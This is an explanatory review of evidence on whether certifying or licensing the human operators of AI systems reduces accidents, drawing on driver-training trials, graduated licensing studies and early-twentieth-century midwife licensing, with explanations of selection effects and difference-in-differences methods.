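# Whether certifying the human operators of AI systems reduces accidents, and how to measure it

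## What operator certification is and how it might prevent accidents

Operator certification is a finding by an examining body, usually based on a test, that a person meets a set standard for running or supervising a machine. Crane operators, pilots and nuclear reactor operators already need it. Regulators now have to decide whether to require it for the operators of AI systems, such as the person who supervises a robotaxi, a fleet of delivery drones or a program that reads X-rays. Would fewer people get hurt if these operators had to be certified?

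Some lawmakers have begun by demanding only that a person be present, which leaves open what that person must be able to do. Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, reported on a proposed Minneapolis ordinance that would put paid human "safety monitors" in self-driving cars. Safety was one motive, but Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, judged that protecting drivers' jobs was the bigger one.

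No published study appears to measure whether certifying the operators of AI systems reduces accidents. The evidence comes from older occupations and is mixed. Furman (2016), then chairman of the US Council of Economic Advisers, told a Senate subcommittee that researchers had studied only a handful of licensing requirements, and that most of the evidence did not show that stricter requirements improved quality, safety or health. He also thought the case for licensing was strongest in jobs where a bad practitioner can do serious harm, such as flying or medicine. Supervising self-driving cars or diagnostic software seems to fit that description, which is a reason to take certification seriously but not evidence that it reduces accidents.

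### Certificates, licences and competence requirements

Training is instruction or practice, such as a defensive driving course. Certification adds a finding about whether the person learned anything. *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that ISACA, a professional body for people who audit and secure computer systems, is adding an AI governance credential to its certifications. The law does not require anyone to hold it.

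A licence is a certificate that the law requires before a person may do the work. In the United States, for example, a physician needs a state licence. A competence requirement is looser. The law requires a firm to use competent or trained people, but it doesn't require an examination or a certificate. The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight for high-risk systems is an example. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) interpret that duty as demanding "genuine preparedness and capacity for effective intervention".

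Everyday usage often confuses certification with licensing. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the "certified nurse aide", whose credential is in effect a licence because certain work in American nursing facilities requires it. Physicians usually hold both a state licence and a certificate from a specialty board. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Will I need a license or certification for my job?* (2016) uses "certification" only for credentials that the law does not require. By that definition, about 22 percent of employed Americans held a licence in 2015, and about 3 percent held a certification but no licence. A wider definition that includes legally required credentials is more useful for studying accidents, because the examination can be the same whether or not the law requires it.

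A credential's legal force matters a good deal once something has gone wrong. A physician who loses the licence has to stop practising, while someone who loses a voluntary state certification loses the title but, as the National Governors Association notes, may keep working.

### How a certificate could lower accidents

Certification could most obviously prevent accidents by keeping unsuitable operators out of the job. Kleiner (2015), in *Our Guild-Ridden Economy*, describes regulators who screen entrants and bar those whose skills or character suggest they would do poor work. This requires the law, or at least employers, to insist that operators be certified, and it works only as well as the test distinguishes good candidates from bad ones.

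Candidates also study for examinations, which may make even those who would have passed anyway safer operators. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021) traces this argument to the economist Carl Shapiro, who held that licensing increases practitioners' training. He argued that the extra training leaves people better off when customers cannot observe it, but worse off when they can, because some would have been content to pay less for a practitioner with less training. Accidents complicate this argument because a person hit by a robotaxi did not choose its supervisor and had no chance to observe that supervisor's training.

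A certifying body can also monitor operators after the examination. Kleiner lists this as a possible benefit, since regulators can discipline people already in the occupation who fall below the standard, and revoke their licences if necessary. The threat of discipline may make operators more careful even if the body seldom carries it out. This works only if reports of bad performance reach the body.

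Finally, certification might prevent accidents by giving employers information about operators' ability. A firm hiring drone supervisors cannot easily tell which applicants would notice a failing aircraft, and a certificate might help it choose. The economist George Akerlof developed the theory that markets work badly when buyers cannot see quality, and Hayne Leland later applied it to licensing. Certification could work this way without being legally required, as long as the certificate tracks ability and employers consider it when hiring.

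These routes would affect accident records differently. If certification only excludes people, no individual operator gets safer, and the improvement comes entirely from the change in who does the job. If people learn by preparing for the test, the same operator should have fewer accidents afterward than before.

### How it could fail or do harm

The test may measure the wrong skill. The Future Skills Centre's *Occupational licensing*, a summary of a report on American licensing, describes requirements as often "not in sync with the skills needed for the job". A written exam on regulations, for instance, may reveal little about whether someone will spot an odd movement on a screen. Some requirements do not concern skill at all. *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility* notes that whether someone can pay a licensing fee is a poor indicator of whether they can work safely. Cox and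 Foster, in a paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, concluded that well-designed entry requirements can protect the public, but that many existing restrictions did not appear to raise quality.

Even a good test measures a person's ability only on the day they take it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial control rooms where operators had gone from running the process by hand to watching a computer run it. Bainbridge argued that recall depends on how often a person uses the knowledge, and asked readers to think of a school subject they had once passed an exam in and ignored since. Manual skills, especially timing, also fade. Most certificates expire and need renewal, which helps if operators must demonstrate the skill again but probably does little if they only fill in a form and pay a fee.

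Certification could also reduce the supply of operators. *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, which draws on American data from 2015 to 2022, found that licensing significantly reduces the chance that a worker enters an occupation. Kleiner warns that some customers may end up unable to afford any service. The effect on safety depends on how the work is done instead. If a delivery firm cannot find enough certified drone supervisors, it may send parcels by van, and a count of drone accidents will miss any van collisions. Or the firm may give each certified person more drones to watch. The number of operators involved could be very large. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, tells ordinary readers that the human overseer is probably one of them.

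Certified operators may also become overconfident. A supervisor who has passed a course on emergency takeovers might let a doubtful situation run longer than an untrained colleague would, expecting to be able to step in, and then act too late. The operating company can make the same mistake if it cuts back on alarms or staff because its operators are certified.

### Why fewer accidents among certified operators may prove nothing

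A hypothetical company has 100 drone operators, who each fly 1,000 hours a year. Half are careful and have one accident per 10,000 hours, while the other half are hasty and have three. The operators can earn a voluntary certificate, which has no effect on how they fly. Careful operators are more likely to sign up for the exam, so 40 of the 50 careful operators get the certificate, compared with only 10 of the 50 hasty ones.

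| Group | Hours flown by careful operators | Hours flown by hasty operators | Accidents in the year | Accidents per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 certified operators | 40,000 | 10,000 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 1.4 |
| 50 uncertified operators | 10,000 | 40,000 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 2.6 |

The certified group has a little over half as many accidents as the uncertified group, and the certificate did nothing.

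The last column is the accident rate, which is accidents divided by exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an accident could happen, measured here in hours flown. For a diagnostic program, it would be the number of cases read. Comparing accident counts without accounting for exposure can reverse the result. If the certified operators had flown twice as many hours at the same rate, they would have had 14 accidents to the other group's 13 and looked more dangerous.

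The gap in the table is a selection effect, a difference in results that arises because safer or more able people obtain the certificate, not because the certificate changed them. If the company persuaded everyone to get certified, it would still have 20 accidents a year. But if the law required a licence that barred the 50 uncertified operators, and people like the certified 50 took over their hours, the yearly total would drop from 20 to 14, even though the examination still taught nobody anything. The same gap that misleads a study of a voluntary certificate therefore allows a licence to prevent accidents through the exclusion route, so a researcher needs to know whether the data come from a voluntary certificate or a licence.

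A confounder, which is something that differs between the compared groups or periods and also affects accidents, can produce the same figures. Suppose all 100 operators are equally careful and the risk depends only on the time of day, with one accident per 10,000 flight hours by day and three by night. If the company gives its certified staff 40,000 day hours and 10,000 night hours, and its uncertified staff the reverse, the certified staff again have 7 accidents and the uncertified staff 13.

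Researchers can sometimes avoid both problems with a natural experiment, in which a rule or event, rather than a researcher, splits people into comparable groups. Suppose a flood closes the examination centre in March, so candidates booked for that month fly uncertified until autumn, while those booked for February take the test on time. Candidates' booking months did not depend on anything about them. If everyone booked for February, including those who failed, has the same accident rate over that period as everyone booked for March, the certificate probably does little.

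The US Department of Labor reviewed doctoral research on Uber rides in New Jersey, in which drivers with a New York City licence had better safety indicators than drivers without one. The reviewers rated the causal evidence as low because other factors had probably contributed. In *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, Hall, Hicks and colleagues (2026) relied on the app's practice of assigning drivers by proximity, which is close to random assignment. They found no consistent evidence that licensing improved outcomes for passengers.

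Because accidents are rare, chance also makes the groups hard to compare. If both groups worked equal hours and had the same underlying risk, 20 accidents would still split 7 to 13, or more unevenly, about a quarter of the time. Researchers therefore often measure a more frequent outcome, called a proxy, instead of accidents. Hall and colleagues used passengers' ratings and sensor data on driving behaviour. Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine (2026), in *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing*, used consumer ratings and found that licensing was not generally associated with higher ones. A proxy is useful only to the extent that it is linked to the harm in question, and different proxies can give conflicting results. In the work that the Department of Labor reviewed, licensed drivers did better on the safety indicators but worse on the ratings.

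### What changes when the machine is an AI system

Unlike a crane operator, who moves the load, the operator of an AI system more often watches the system do the work. Baum and Laux distinguish two roles for a person overseeing such a system. A human "gate" has to act before anything happens, like a clinician whose signature releases a diagnosis, while a human "switch" can stop or redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. One person can be both. In their example, a person must confirm a car's lane changes, but the car picks its own route unless the person objects. The car also brakes in an emergency faster than any human could intervene, so there is hardly any live supervision of that function.

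The switch position is hard on people. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This limits certification, because an examination can screen out people who lack a skill that others have, but it cannot select people who stay attentive if everyone's attention fades. In the fatal 2018 Uber collision in Arizona, the safety driver of the self-driving car was streaming a television show. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, regards this as the predictable result of asking a person to monitor a mostly reliable machine.

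When the operator has to act, something has usually gone wrong already, so the operator needs more skill than normal running requires but has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. This supports a demanding certification standard, and it counts against an examination that operators take only once, at the start of their careers, or one that covers only known faults. Bainbridge argued that nobody can teach the unknown properties of a system, but people can practise solving problems with the information they have.

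Even an alert operator may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Htin describes a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire, in which participants followed a guide robot that had already malfunctioned instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. Certification might reduce the bias if the test includes cases where the system fails. Htin argues for training on failures and points to US Federal Railroad Administration rules that require training on the limits of automated train control. A course built around a system that works well could instead increase the bias by teaching people to trust the system.

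Suppliers also keep updating AI systems after operators have been certified, so someone certified on one version may not be competent on the next, even if their skill hasn't declined. Updates also make it harder to measure whether certification works. Suppose the invented drone company puts all 100 operators through the useless examination in January, and a software update that same month halves everyone's accident rate. Accidents fall from 20 a year to 10, and a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the drop to the examination.

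## Car drivers: randomised trials of training and staged licences

Randomisation, or deciding by lot who gets the training, guards against both selection effects and confounders. With enough people, the trained and untrained groups start out alike in caution, ability, income and unmeasured traits. They also experience the same changes in roads and machines. If their accident rates then differ by more than chance would explain, the training is the likely cause.

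Researchers have run several randomised trials with car drivers, using crashes as the outcome. These trials tested training rather than the licence itself, so they are mainly evidence about whether preparing for an examination makes people safer.

A trial in Maryland shows why random assignment matters. Farmer and Wells (2015), in *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training*, followed 2,976 driving school graduates aged 16 or 17. They offered a randomly chosen half a free 90-minute course on avoiding skids, but only 234 of those 1,481 teenagers completed it.

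| Group | Police-reported crashes per 100,000 days |
|---|---|
| Got the offer and took the course | 6.7 |
| Got the offer but did not take the course | 9.1 |
| Everyone who got the offer | 8.7 |
| Everyone who did not get the offer | 8.6 |

The teenagers who took the course crashed about a quarter less often than those who turned it down, but they had only 12 crashes in total, so the difference could be luck. Overall, the group offered the course did no better than the group that wasn't. This second comparison is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as the lottery formed them, whether or not people took the training. It keeps the comparison fair but dilutes the effect. Only 16 percent took the course, so even a good course would barely have changed the group's average, and Farmer and Wells could not rule out a benefit to those who completed it.

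### The DeKalb County trial

American high schools had taught driving for decades before anyone tested it properly. The standard course had 30 hours in the classroom and six behind the wheel. By the early 1960s its supporters could cite 30 studies, most of them favourable, but many compared students who chose the course with students who did not. *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum* (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009) reports that when one team adjusted for intelligence and social class in 1966, the difference in collisions disappeared.

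The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then paid more than $4 million for a trial in DeKalb County, in the suburbs of Atlanta, Georgia. The researchers recruited 16,338 high-school students who said they wanted a licence as soon as possible. They sorted the students by school, sex, grades and family background, then randomly assigned those in each category to three groups of roughly 5,450.

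One group got a course of more than 70 hours, with simulators, a practice range and some night driving. Its designers had listed over 1,700 driving behaviours and had experts rate how much each mattered to safety. Another group got a course of 20 to 30 hours, which covered little beyond what the licence test required and included only an hour on the road. The control group got no course from the schools and learned from parents, friends or commercial instructors. All three groups faced the same state licence test.

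Smith (1994), in *Research Agenda For An Improved Novice Driver Education Program*, told Congress that NHTSA had hoped for 10 to 15 percent fewer crashes. Williams and colleagues estimated that the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 15 percent or more, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect closer to 10 percent.

Over the first two years, the students assigned to training had about as many crashes as the controls. In the original report, *Evaluation of safe performance secondary school driver education curriculum demonstration project*, Stock, Weaver and colleagues (1983) found that among students who obtained licences, both trained groups had significantly fewer crashes than the controls in their first six months of licensed driving. Smith notes that this advantage had gone by the end of the first year.

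NHTSA followed up again in 1986, when 87 percent of the students had at least four years of driving experience. The short-course students now had about 6 percent fewer crashes than the controls, while the long-course students had no significant reduction. It is hard to see why a minimal course would work better than one more than twice as long. With two courses and several follow-up dates, a single modest reduction may well be due to chance.

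Other researchers reanalysed the data and reached a gloomier result. Lund, Williams and Zador, writing in 1986, counted everyone assigned to each group, with or without a licence. They found that long-course students were significantly more likely to crash than controls, and saw no benefit even in the first six months in which students could hold a licence. (The same Williams led the 2009 review, which sides with this analysis.)

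Williams and colleagues object that comparing only licensed drivers undoes the randomisation. Students decided when to get a licence, and the trained ones did so sooner. Licensed controls also reported driving more than licensed trained students, so the trained drivers may have crashed less in those early months because they drove less.

Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, do not accept that the trial settles the matter. They cite a 2011 reanalysis that put the reduction at 13.1 percent in the first six months, when new drivers crash most. They add that the trial predates both current training standards and staged licences.

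The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. A parent may want to know whether a course makes a child safer once driving, while a legislator needs to know whether requiring the course would reduce crashes in the county. Peck (1996), in *Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education*, urged researchers to choose carefully between measuring crashes per licensed driver and crashes per eligible person. Peck concluded that the DeKalb training had increased teenage accidents by leading teenagers to get licences earlier. The count per eligible person is the stronger evidence because only it compares the full groups assigned by the lottery. It makes a large benefit unlikely, though whether the course did net harm is less certain.

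### How an earlier licence can cancel a gain in skill

The number of crashes per eligible person depends on how long people drive and how often they crash while driving. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 teenagers for two years. Without a course, the teenagers drive for an average of one year each and have 20 crashes per 100 years of driving, or 200 crashes in total. A course cuts that rate by a fifth, to 16, but also helps them get their licences three months sooner. They now drive for an average of 1.25 years each, or 1,250 years in total, so they still have 200 crashes despite the lower rate.

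Roberts and Kwan (2001) looked for this effect in *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes*, a review for Cochrane, which pools medical and public health trials. They found three randomised trials with a total of 17,965 participants. In DeKalb, 87 percent of the trained students and 84.3 percent of the controls obtained licences, while 27.5 percent of the trained students and 26.7 percent of the controls had at least one crash. The relative risk, which is the trained group's risk divided by the control group's, was 1.03. Its 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, was 0.98 to 1.09.

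In both groups, the number of students who crashed was about 32 percent of the number who obtained licences. This is only a rough check, because the two counts may not cover quite the same period, but it is consistent with the course slightly increasing the number of drivers without making them less likely to crash.

The New Zealand trial had a much larger gap in how soon students got their licences. Boys who took the course got theirs after 111 days on average, and boys who didn't after 300. For girls it was 105 days against 415. Over 18 months, 16 percent of the trained students crashed, compared with 14.5 percent of the others. The trained students held licences for much more of that time, so the course may have lowered their crash risk per month of licensed driving. But the trial had only 848 students, and the confidence interval for the relative risk of crashing ran from 0.76 to 1.59,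 which is too wide to show whether the course raised or lowered the overall risk.

In the Australian trial, 42 percent of each group crashed. The researchers counted crashes from the day each person got a licence, so they could not have detected any harm from earlier licensing. Roberts and Kwan were worried enough by the overall pattern to recommend that nobody offer such courses outside a randomised trial.

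The best counterexample comes from Denmark, which introduced a new compulsory course in 1986 with defensive driving, closed-track practice and a written test. Williams and colleagues report that crashes fell by 35 percent among drivers affected by the course and by 17 percent among drivers aged 25 to 54, who were not affected. Comparing the two groups helps to account for better roads and cars, but the older drivers aren't a randomised control group, and anything else that changed for young Danes in those years could have contributed.

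### Training for people who already hold a licence

A course for people who already hold licences cannot lead them to get licensed earlier, so trials of these courses avoid one obstacle to finding a benefit. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes*, by Ker, Roberts and colleagues, reviewed 24 randomised trials, 23 American and one Swedish. Twenty tested remedial education for drivers with poor records. Fifteen trials reported crashes, and their pooled relative risk, a weighted average across the trials, was 0.98 (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.01).

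That estimate is fairly precise and shows almost no effect. The review included close to 300,000 people for some outcomes, and Ker and colleagues concluded that they could exclude "even modest benefits". Traffic offences did fall slightly, with a pooled relative risk of 0.96 across 19 trials, but the reviewers suspected bias. They also rated the trials' methods as poor, so the true uncertainty is somewhat greater than the narrow interval suggests. The findings are more relevant to sending bad drivers to a class than to giving new operators a demanding test.

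The evidence on motorcyclists is thinner. In *Motorcycle rider training for preventing road traffic crashes*, Kardamanidis, Martiniuk and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2008 and found 23 studies, only three of them randomised. They judged most of the studies too weak to support any conclusion about crashes. They noted that compulsory training before licensing may put people off completing the licensing process. This could reduce crashes by keeping people off motorcycles, even if the training taught them nothing.

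A larger trial followed in Victoria, Australia. Ivers, Sakashita and colleagues (2016), in *Does an on-road motorcycle coaching program reduce crashes in novice riders?*, recruited 2,399 newly licensed riders and offered half of them a coaching session with four hours of riding. After a year, both groups had the same odds of a crash (odds ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.78 to 1.29). The coached group reported more confidence, more riding and more speeding, and certification might produce the same overconfidence.

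At three months, the coached riders had reported fewer near misses. If the researchers had stopped there and used near misses as a proxy for crashes, they would have concluded that the coaching worked.

### Staged licences and the 18-year-olds

New drivers are in most danger when they first drive alone. *Driver's Education* (Sparks, 2018) reports that researchers put cameras and motion trackers in teenagers' cars. The teenagers were eight times more likely to crash or have a close call in their first three months with a licence than in their last three months with a learner's permit.

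Graduated licensing is meant to soften this change. A new driver first practises under supervision, then drives alone with restrictions, and later gets a full licence. The restrictions typically ban late-night trips and allow few or no teenage passengers. American states began adopting such rules in 1996, mostly for drivers under 18.

Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare them. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) analysed fatal crashes in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. The paper calculated rates by dividing the number of drivers in fatal crashes by the number of all people of the same age, licensed or not. The rate ratios below compare states and periods that restricted both night driving and passengers with those that restricted neither. A ratio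 below 1 means a lower rate with both restrictions.

| Driver's age | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year | Rate ratio under strong rules | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | 0.74 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| 17 | 36.9 | 0.91 | 0.83 to 1.01 |
| 18 | 46.2 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.23 |
| 19 | 44.0 | 1.05 | 0.98 to 1.13 |
| 16 to 19 combined | – | 0.97 | 0.92 to 1.03 |

Strong rules were associated with 26 percent fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12 percent more among 18-year-olds. The researchers estimated that strong and weak rules together were associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers since 1996 and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds, according to MDedge, a medical news service. By that count, the increase at 18 offset about four-fifths of the reduction at 16.

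Masten still thought the rules saved lives overall. *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems* (Masten, 2011), the doctoral dissertation behind the article, estimated a net reduction of 544 fatal crash involvements at ages 16 to 19 over 12 years, 470 of them due to three-stage licensing. That may be right, but the combined ratio in the table is also compatible with no net effect. The study was also not randomised, because states chose when to adopt the rules. The researchers adjusted for other traffic laws but could not adjust for everything.

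Eighteen-year-olds may do worse because the restrictions limited their practice. A driver who has never driven at night or with friends in the car has to learn both at 18, just as the protection ends. Another possible explanation is that some teenagers wait until 18, when most states' rules no longer apply, and then start driving with very little preparation. In Australia the staged rules typically cover every applicant under 25, according to *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018), so waiting until 18 does not avoid them.

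Other studies also found fewer fatal crashes among the youngest drivers. McCartt, Teoh and colleagues (2010), in *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, linked the best-rated laws to 30 percent lower fatal crash rates at ages 15 to 17. *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (NIH, 2011) summarised three NIH-funded studies and put the reduction at 8 to 14 percent for ages 16 and 17. But a study that stops at 17 cannot detect crashes that are delayed until 18. The survey report *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* cites Fell and colleagues, a second team that linked strong rules to higher fatal crash rates at 18.

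Georgia offers some evidence against a complete shift. *Impact of Georgia's teenage and adult driver responsibility act* reports a lasting decline in fatal crash rates among drivers aged 16 to 19, based on 15.5 years of follow-up after the state's 1997 law. The law also targeted speeding and drink-driving, so staged licences may not account for all of the decline.

Walshe and colleagues compared Ohio drivers who got their licences at 16 with those who waited until 18. Applicants under 18 must take 24 hours of classes and eight hours of professional driving lessons, practise for 50 hours and hold a permit for six months. Applicants who are 18 or older don't have to do any of this. Among people who first took the road test in 2018, those licensed at 18 had 179.9 crashes per 1,000 drivers in their first year, compared with 129.7 for those licensed at 16. The 16-year-olds' rate was still 19 percent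 lower after the researchers adjusted for neighbourhood income and education, time with a permit and test results.

This is consistent with the idea that skipping the preparation is dangerous, but does not prove it. Nearly all drivers licensed at ages 21 to 24 had also skipped the training, and their rate was 130.5, about the same as the 16-year-olds'. Age probably matters, and the reasons some people wait until 18 may matter too. The Ohio figures are also rates per licensed driver, so they cannot show whether the rules reduced crashes among young people as a whole.

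### Restricting exposure is different from testing competence

A ban on driving after 11 p.m. prevents night crashes regardless of the driver's skill. Much of graduated licensing's effect at 16 probably comes from restricting driving in this way. In Masten's dissertation, a night limit starting at 11 p.m., a limit of one teenage passenger and a learner stage of nine to 12 months were each associated with fewer fatal crashes at ages 16 to 19 combined. Required hours of supervised driving were the only component with no such association. The learner stage could reduce crashes by giving teenagers practice or by delaying unsupervised driving, but the result for supervised hours gives little support to the practice explanation.

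Training can improve test results without reducing crashes. The DeKalb students gained knowledge and skill, but a later NHTSA review noted that no one had shown that these gains led to safer driving over the long term. In the Australian trial, trained drivers knew more about the law and safety but crashed just as often. For this reason, Roberts and Kwan did not count driving skill as an outcome.

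Still, road test results are related to crash risk. In Ohio, each failed attempt before getting a licence was associated with an 11 percent higher crash rate in the first two months of driving and an 8 percent higher rate over the first year. But about 30 percent of Ohio applicants failed the first time and 95 percent eventually got a licence, which suggests that a test with easy retakes mostly delays weak candidates and excludes few of them.

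These studies give little support for requiring a course and some for restricting what beginners may do. None of them compares drivers who had to pass a test with similar drivers who did not, so they do not show what effect the test itself has. That effect also matters for driverless cars if companies treat an ordinary driving licence as proof that a remote assistant is competent.

### Counting everyone who could have got the licence

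In Louisiana, data on licence holders alone would have wrongly suggested that a new training law made driving more dangerous. From 1993 the state required 15-year-olds to take a long and fairly expensive course before they could drive, while 16-year-olds needed only six hours. About a third fewer 15-year-olds got licences. Williams and colleagues found that crashes per 15-year-old fell by 11 to 20 percent, but crashes per licensed 15-year-old rose.

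A fair study therefore has to include everyone eligible for the licence, even people who fail, give up or never apply, and count their accidents from the day they become eligible. It also has to continue after the restrictions end, as the fatal crashes at 18 show. For a licence to supervise delivery drones, this would mean following all the applicants and continuing after the newly licensed ones begin to work alone.

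Such follow-up is difficult even with a state's driving records. By 1986 so many of the DeKalb students no longer held Georgia licences that NHTSA saw no point in tracking the rest, and Georgia removed the project from its files.

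## Midwives and electricians: licensing laws adopted state by state

American states have often introduced the same occupational licence years or decades apart, so researchers can compare people doing the same job in states that require the licence and states that don't yet. None of the driver studies could make this comparison. A national rule, like the American one for crane operators, leaves no unlicensed states to compare. The best evidence of this kind comes from midwives in the early twentieth century, whose licensing seems to have saved lives. Studies of electricians have found no such benefit.

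### Difference-in-differences

Suppose one state starts licensing midwives in 1915 and its neighbour never does. These invented figures are deaths of mothers per 100,000 births.

| State | 1910 | 1920 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed from 1915 | 700 | 600 | −100 |
| Never licensed | 650 | 610 | −40 |

Comparing the two states in 1920 would understate the licence's effect, at only 10 fewer deaths, because the licensing state started out worse. If we instead compared 1910 with 1920 inside that state, we would get 100 fewer deaths, which is too many because deaths were also falling next door. Difference-in-differences subtracts the neighbouring state's fall of 40 from the licensing state's fall of 100, giving an estimate of 60 fewer deaths.

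That answer is right only if deaths in the licensing state would also have fallen by 40 without the law, which is called the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, but they can check whether deaths in the two states followed similar trends before 1915. Even if they did, the licensing state may have opened free clinics in the same year, and the estimated effect of licensing would then include any effect of the clinics.

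To study laws that many states adopted at different times, economists long relied on a regression called two-way fixed effects. It gives each state its own average level and each year its own nationwide shift, and in effect averages many two-state comparisons like the one above. In some of these comparisons, however, the comparison state already has the law. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) explains these "forbidden comparisons", which distort the estimate most when a law's effect differs between states or changes over time.

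Suppose a law prevents 30 deaths per 100,000 births after five years and 60 after fifteen. One state adopts it in 1910 and another in 1920. Between 1915 and 1925, deaths per 100,000 births fall by 30 in the first state, because the law's effect is still growing, and by 30 in the second, because the law is new. Subtracting one decline from the other gives an estimated effect of zero, even though the law prevents deaths in both states.

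Newer methods compare an adopting state only with states that do not yet have the law, as *A Generalized Difference-in-Differences Estimator for Randomized Stepped-Wedge and Observational Staggered Adoption Settings* (2024) describes. These methods give less precise estimates, according to *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025).

### What the midwifery laws required

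In 1900 most American women gave birth at home with a single attendant, either a doctor or a midwife. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) studied how maternal deaths changed as 22 states began to license midwives between 1900 and 1940. Eight states had licensed them earlier, starting with Illinois in 1877, and the rest still did not in 1940.

Eighteen of the 22 states have death records from both before and after the law, though the early records are sparse. The Census Bureau covered only 10 states in 1900 and did not cover all 48 until 1933. Of the study's 1,296 state-years, only about 130 come from adopting states before their laws, or roughly seven years per state.

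The requirements for a midwife's licence varied widely. Mississippi had no exam and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. Wisconsin required a diploma from a midwifery school and a pass in a 12-question exam, with questions on topics such as the symptoms of kidney trouble in pregnancy. From 1907, New York City required 20 deliveries under a physician's supervision.

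Many laws also limited what a midwife could do. Several states banned midwives from using forceps and drugs, and New York, Maryland and West Virginia even banned them from doing vaginal examinations. So the study measures the combined effect of training midwives, excluding some of them and restricting what the rest could do. Some of the benefit may have come from the restrictions, as with night driving limits for teenagers.

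### How much mothers' deaths fell

Licensing midwives cut maternal deaths by about 7 percent. Over the whole period, these deaths averaged 648 per 100,000 births. The standard error in the version with the most controls implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about a 3 to 12 percent reduction.

Midwives attended about 40 percent of births before the First World War and doctors attended the rest, so the effect on midwives' clients must have been larger than the effect across all births. Anderson and colleagues calculate that deaths among midwives' clients fell by 18 percent, assuming that midwives' share of births held steady and that only their clients benefited.

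The same calculation gives a result that is harder to believe for later years. The estimated reduction in maternal deaths after 1919 is still about 6 percent, but by 1935 midwives attended at most 13 percent of births. If their clients had been dying at the same rate as other mothers, licensing would have had to prevent nearly half of the deaths among them. That isn't impossible, since a Swedish estimate of the effect of replacing untrained attendants with trained midwives is about that large.

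The differences between states are more consistent with the laws having reduced deaths. Black mothers used midwives far more than white mothers did, and deaths fell by about 9 percent in states where the Black share of the population was above the median. The other states showed no reduction. The estimated effect was also larger in cities, where officials reportedly enforced the laws more strictly.

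For anyone designing a certificate, the comparison between types of licence matters most.

| What the licence required | States with data before and after | Estimated fall in maternal deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction from a nurse or health officer | 8 | 5% |
| An exam | 5 | 5% |
| Graduation from a midwifery school, with some exceptions | 5 | 13% |

The exam states did no better than those that required only basic instruction. The schooling states appear to have done much better, but there were only five of them, so the difference could be chance. Anderson and colleagues could not reject the possibility that all three types of law worked equally well.

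### Deaths that a midwife's licence should not have changed

Licensing midwives cannot prevent malaria, so if malaria deaths had also dropped when the laws came in, something else was probably improving health in those states. Anderson and colleagues checked deaths from tuberculosis, malaria and influenza and found no drop in any of them. In the simpler version of the analysis, tuberculosis deaths rose by about 4 percent, a statistically significant increase. This suggests that the licensing states differed slightly from the others in their trends, although it hardly points to a general improvement in health. The rise shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed each state its own trend.

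The fall in mothers' deaths could also reflect growing knowledge of germs among doctors, nurses and families everywhere, rather than licensing. If so, cleaner habits should also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth. Tetanus deaths did not fall. Deaths from the other infections fell by an estimated 4 percent, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall as big as the one among mothers, so this check is weaker than the estimate suggests.

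The most convincing comparison is with deaths from causes other than childbirth among women aged 15 to 44. The rate of these deaths fell by only 1 percent, with a range from a 4 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. This also makes it unlikely that midwives and doctors were hiding maternal deaths under other causes on a large scale.

Deaths did not appear to fall faster in licensing states in the years just before a law. The laws also did not coincide with a faster shift to hospital births, as far as one can tell from the data on hospital cots. The researchers gave more weight to states with more births. Mendez warns in *Difference-in-Differences for Regional Data* that this choice can change such results dramatically, but here counting every state equally still gave a fall in deaths of nearly 7 percent.

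The study used the older regression, so forbidden comparisons are a concern, but they probably make the benefit look too small. Maternal deaths were about 6 to 7 percent lower one or two years after a law and 8 to 11 percent lower after five years or more. When an effect grows over time like this, the older method subtracts real gains from its estimate.

City records from 1900 to 1917 showed a similar fall of 6.7 percent when the researchers allowed each city its own trend. When they left out those trends, the estimate was about 20 percent, so the result can depend heavily on what researchers assume would have happened without the laws.

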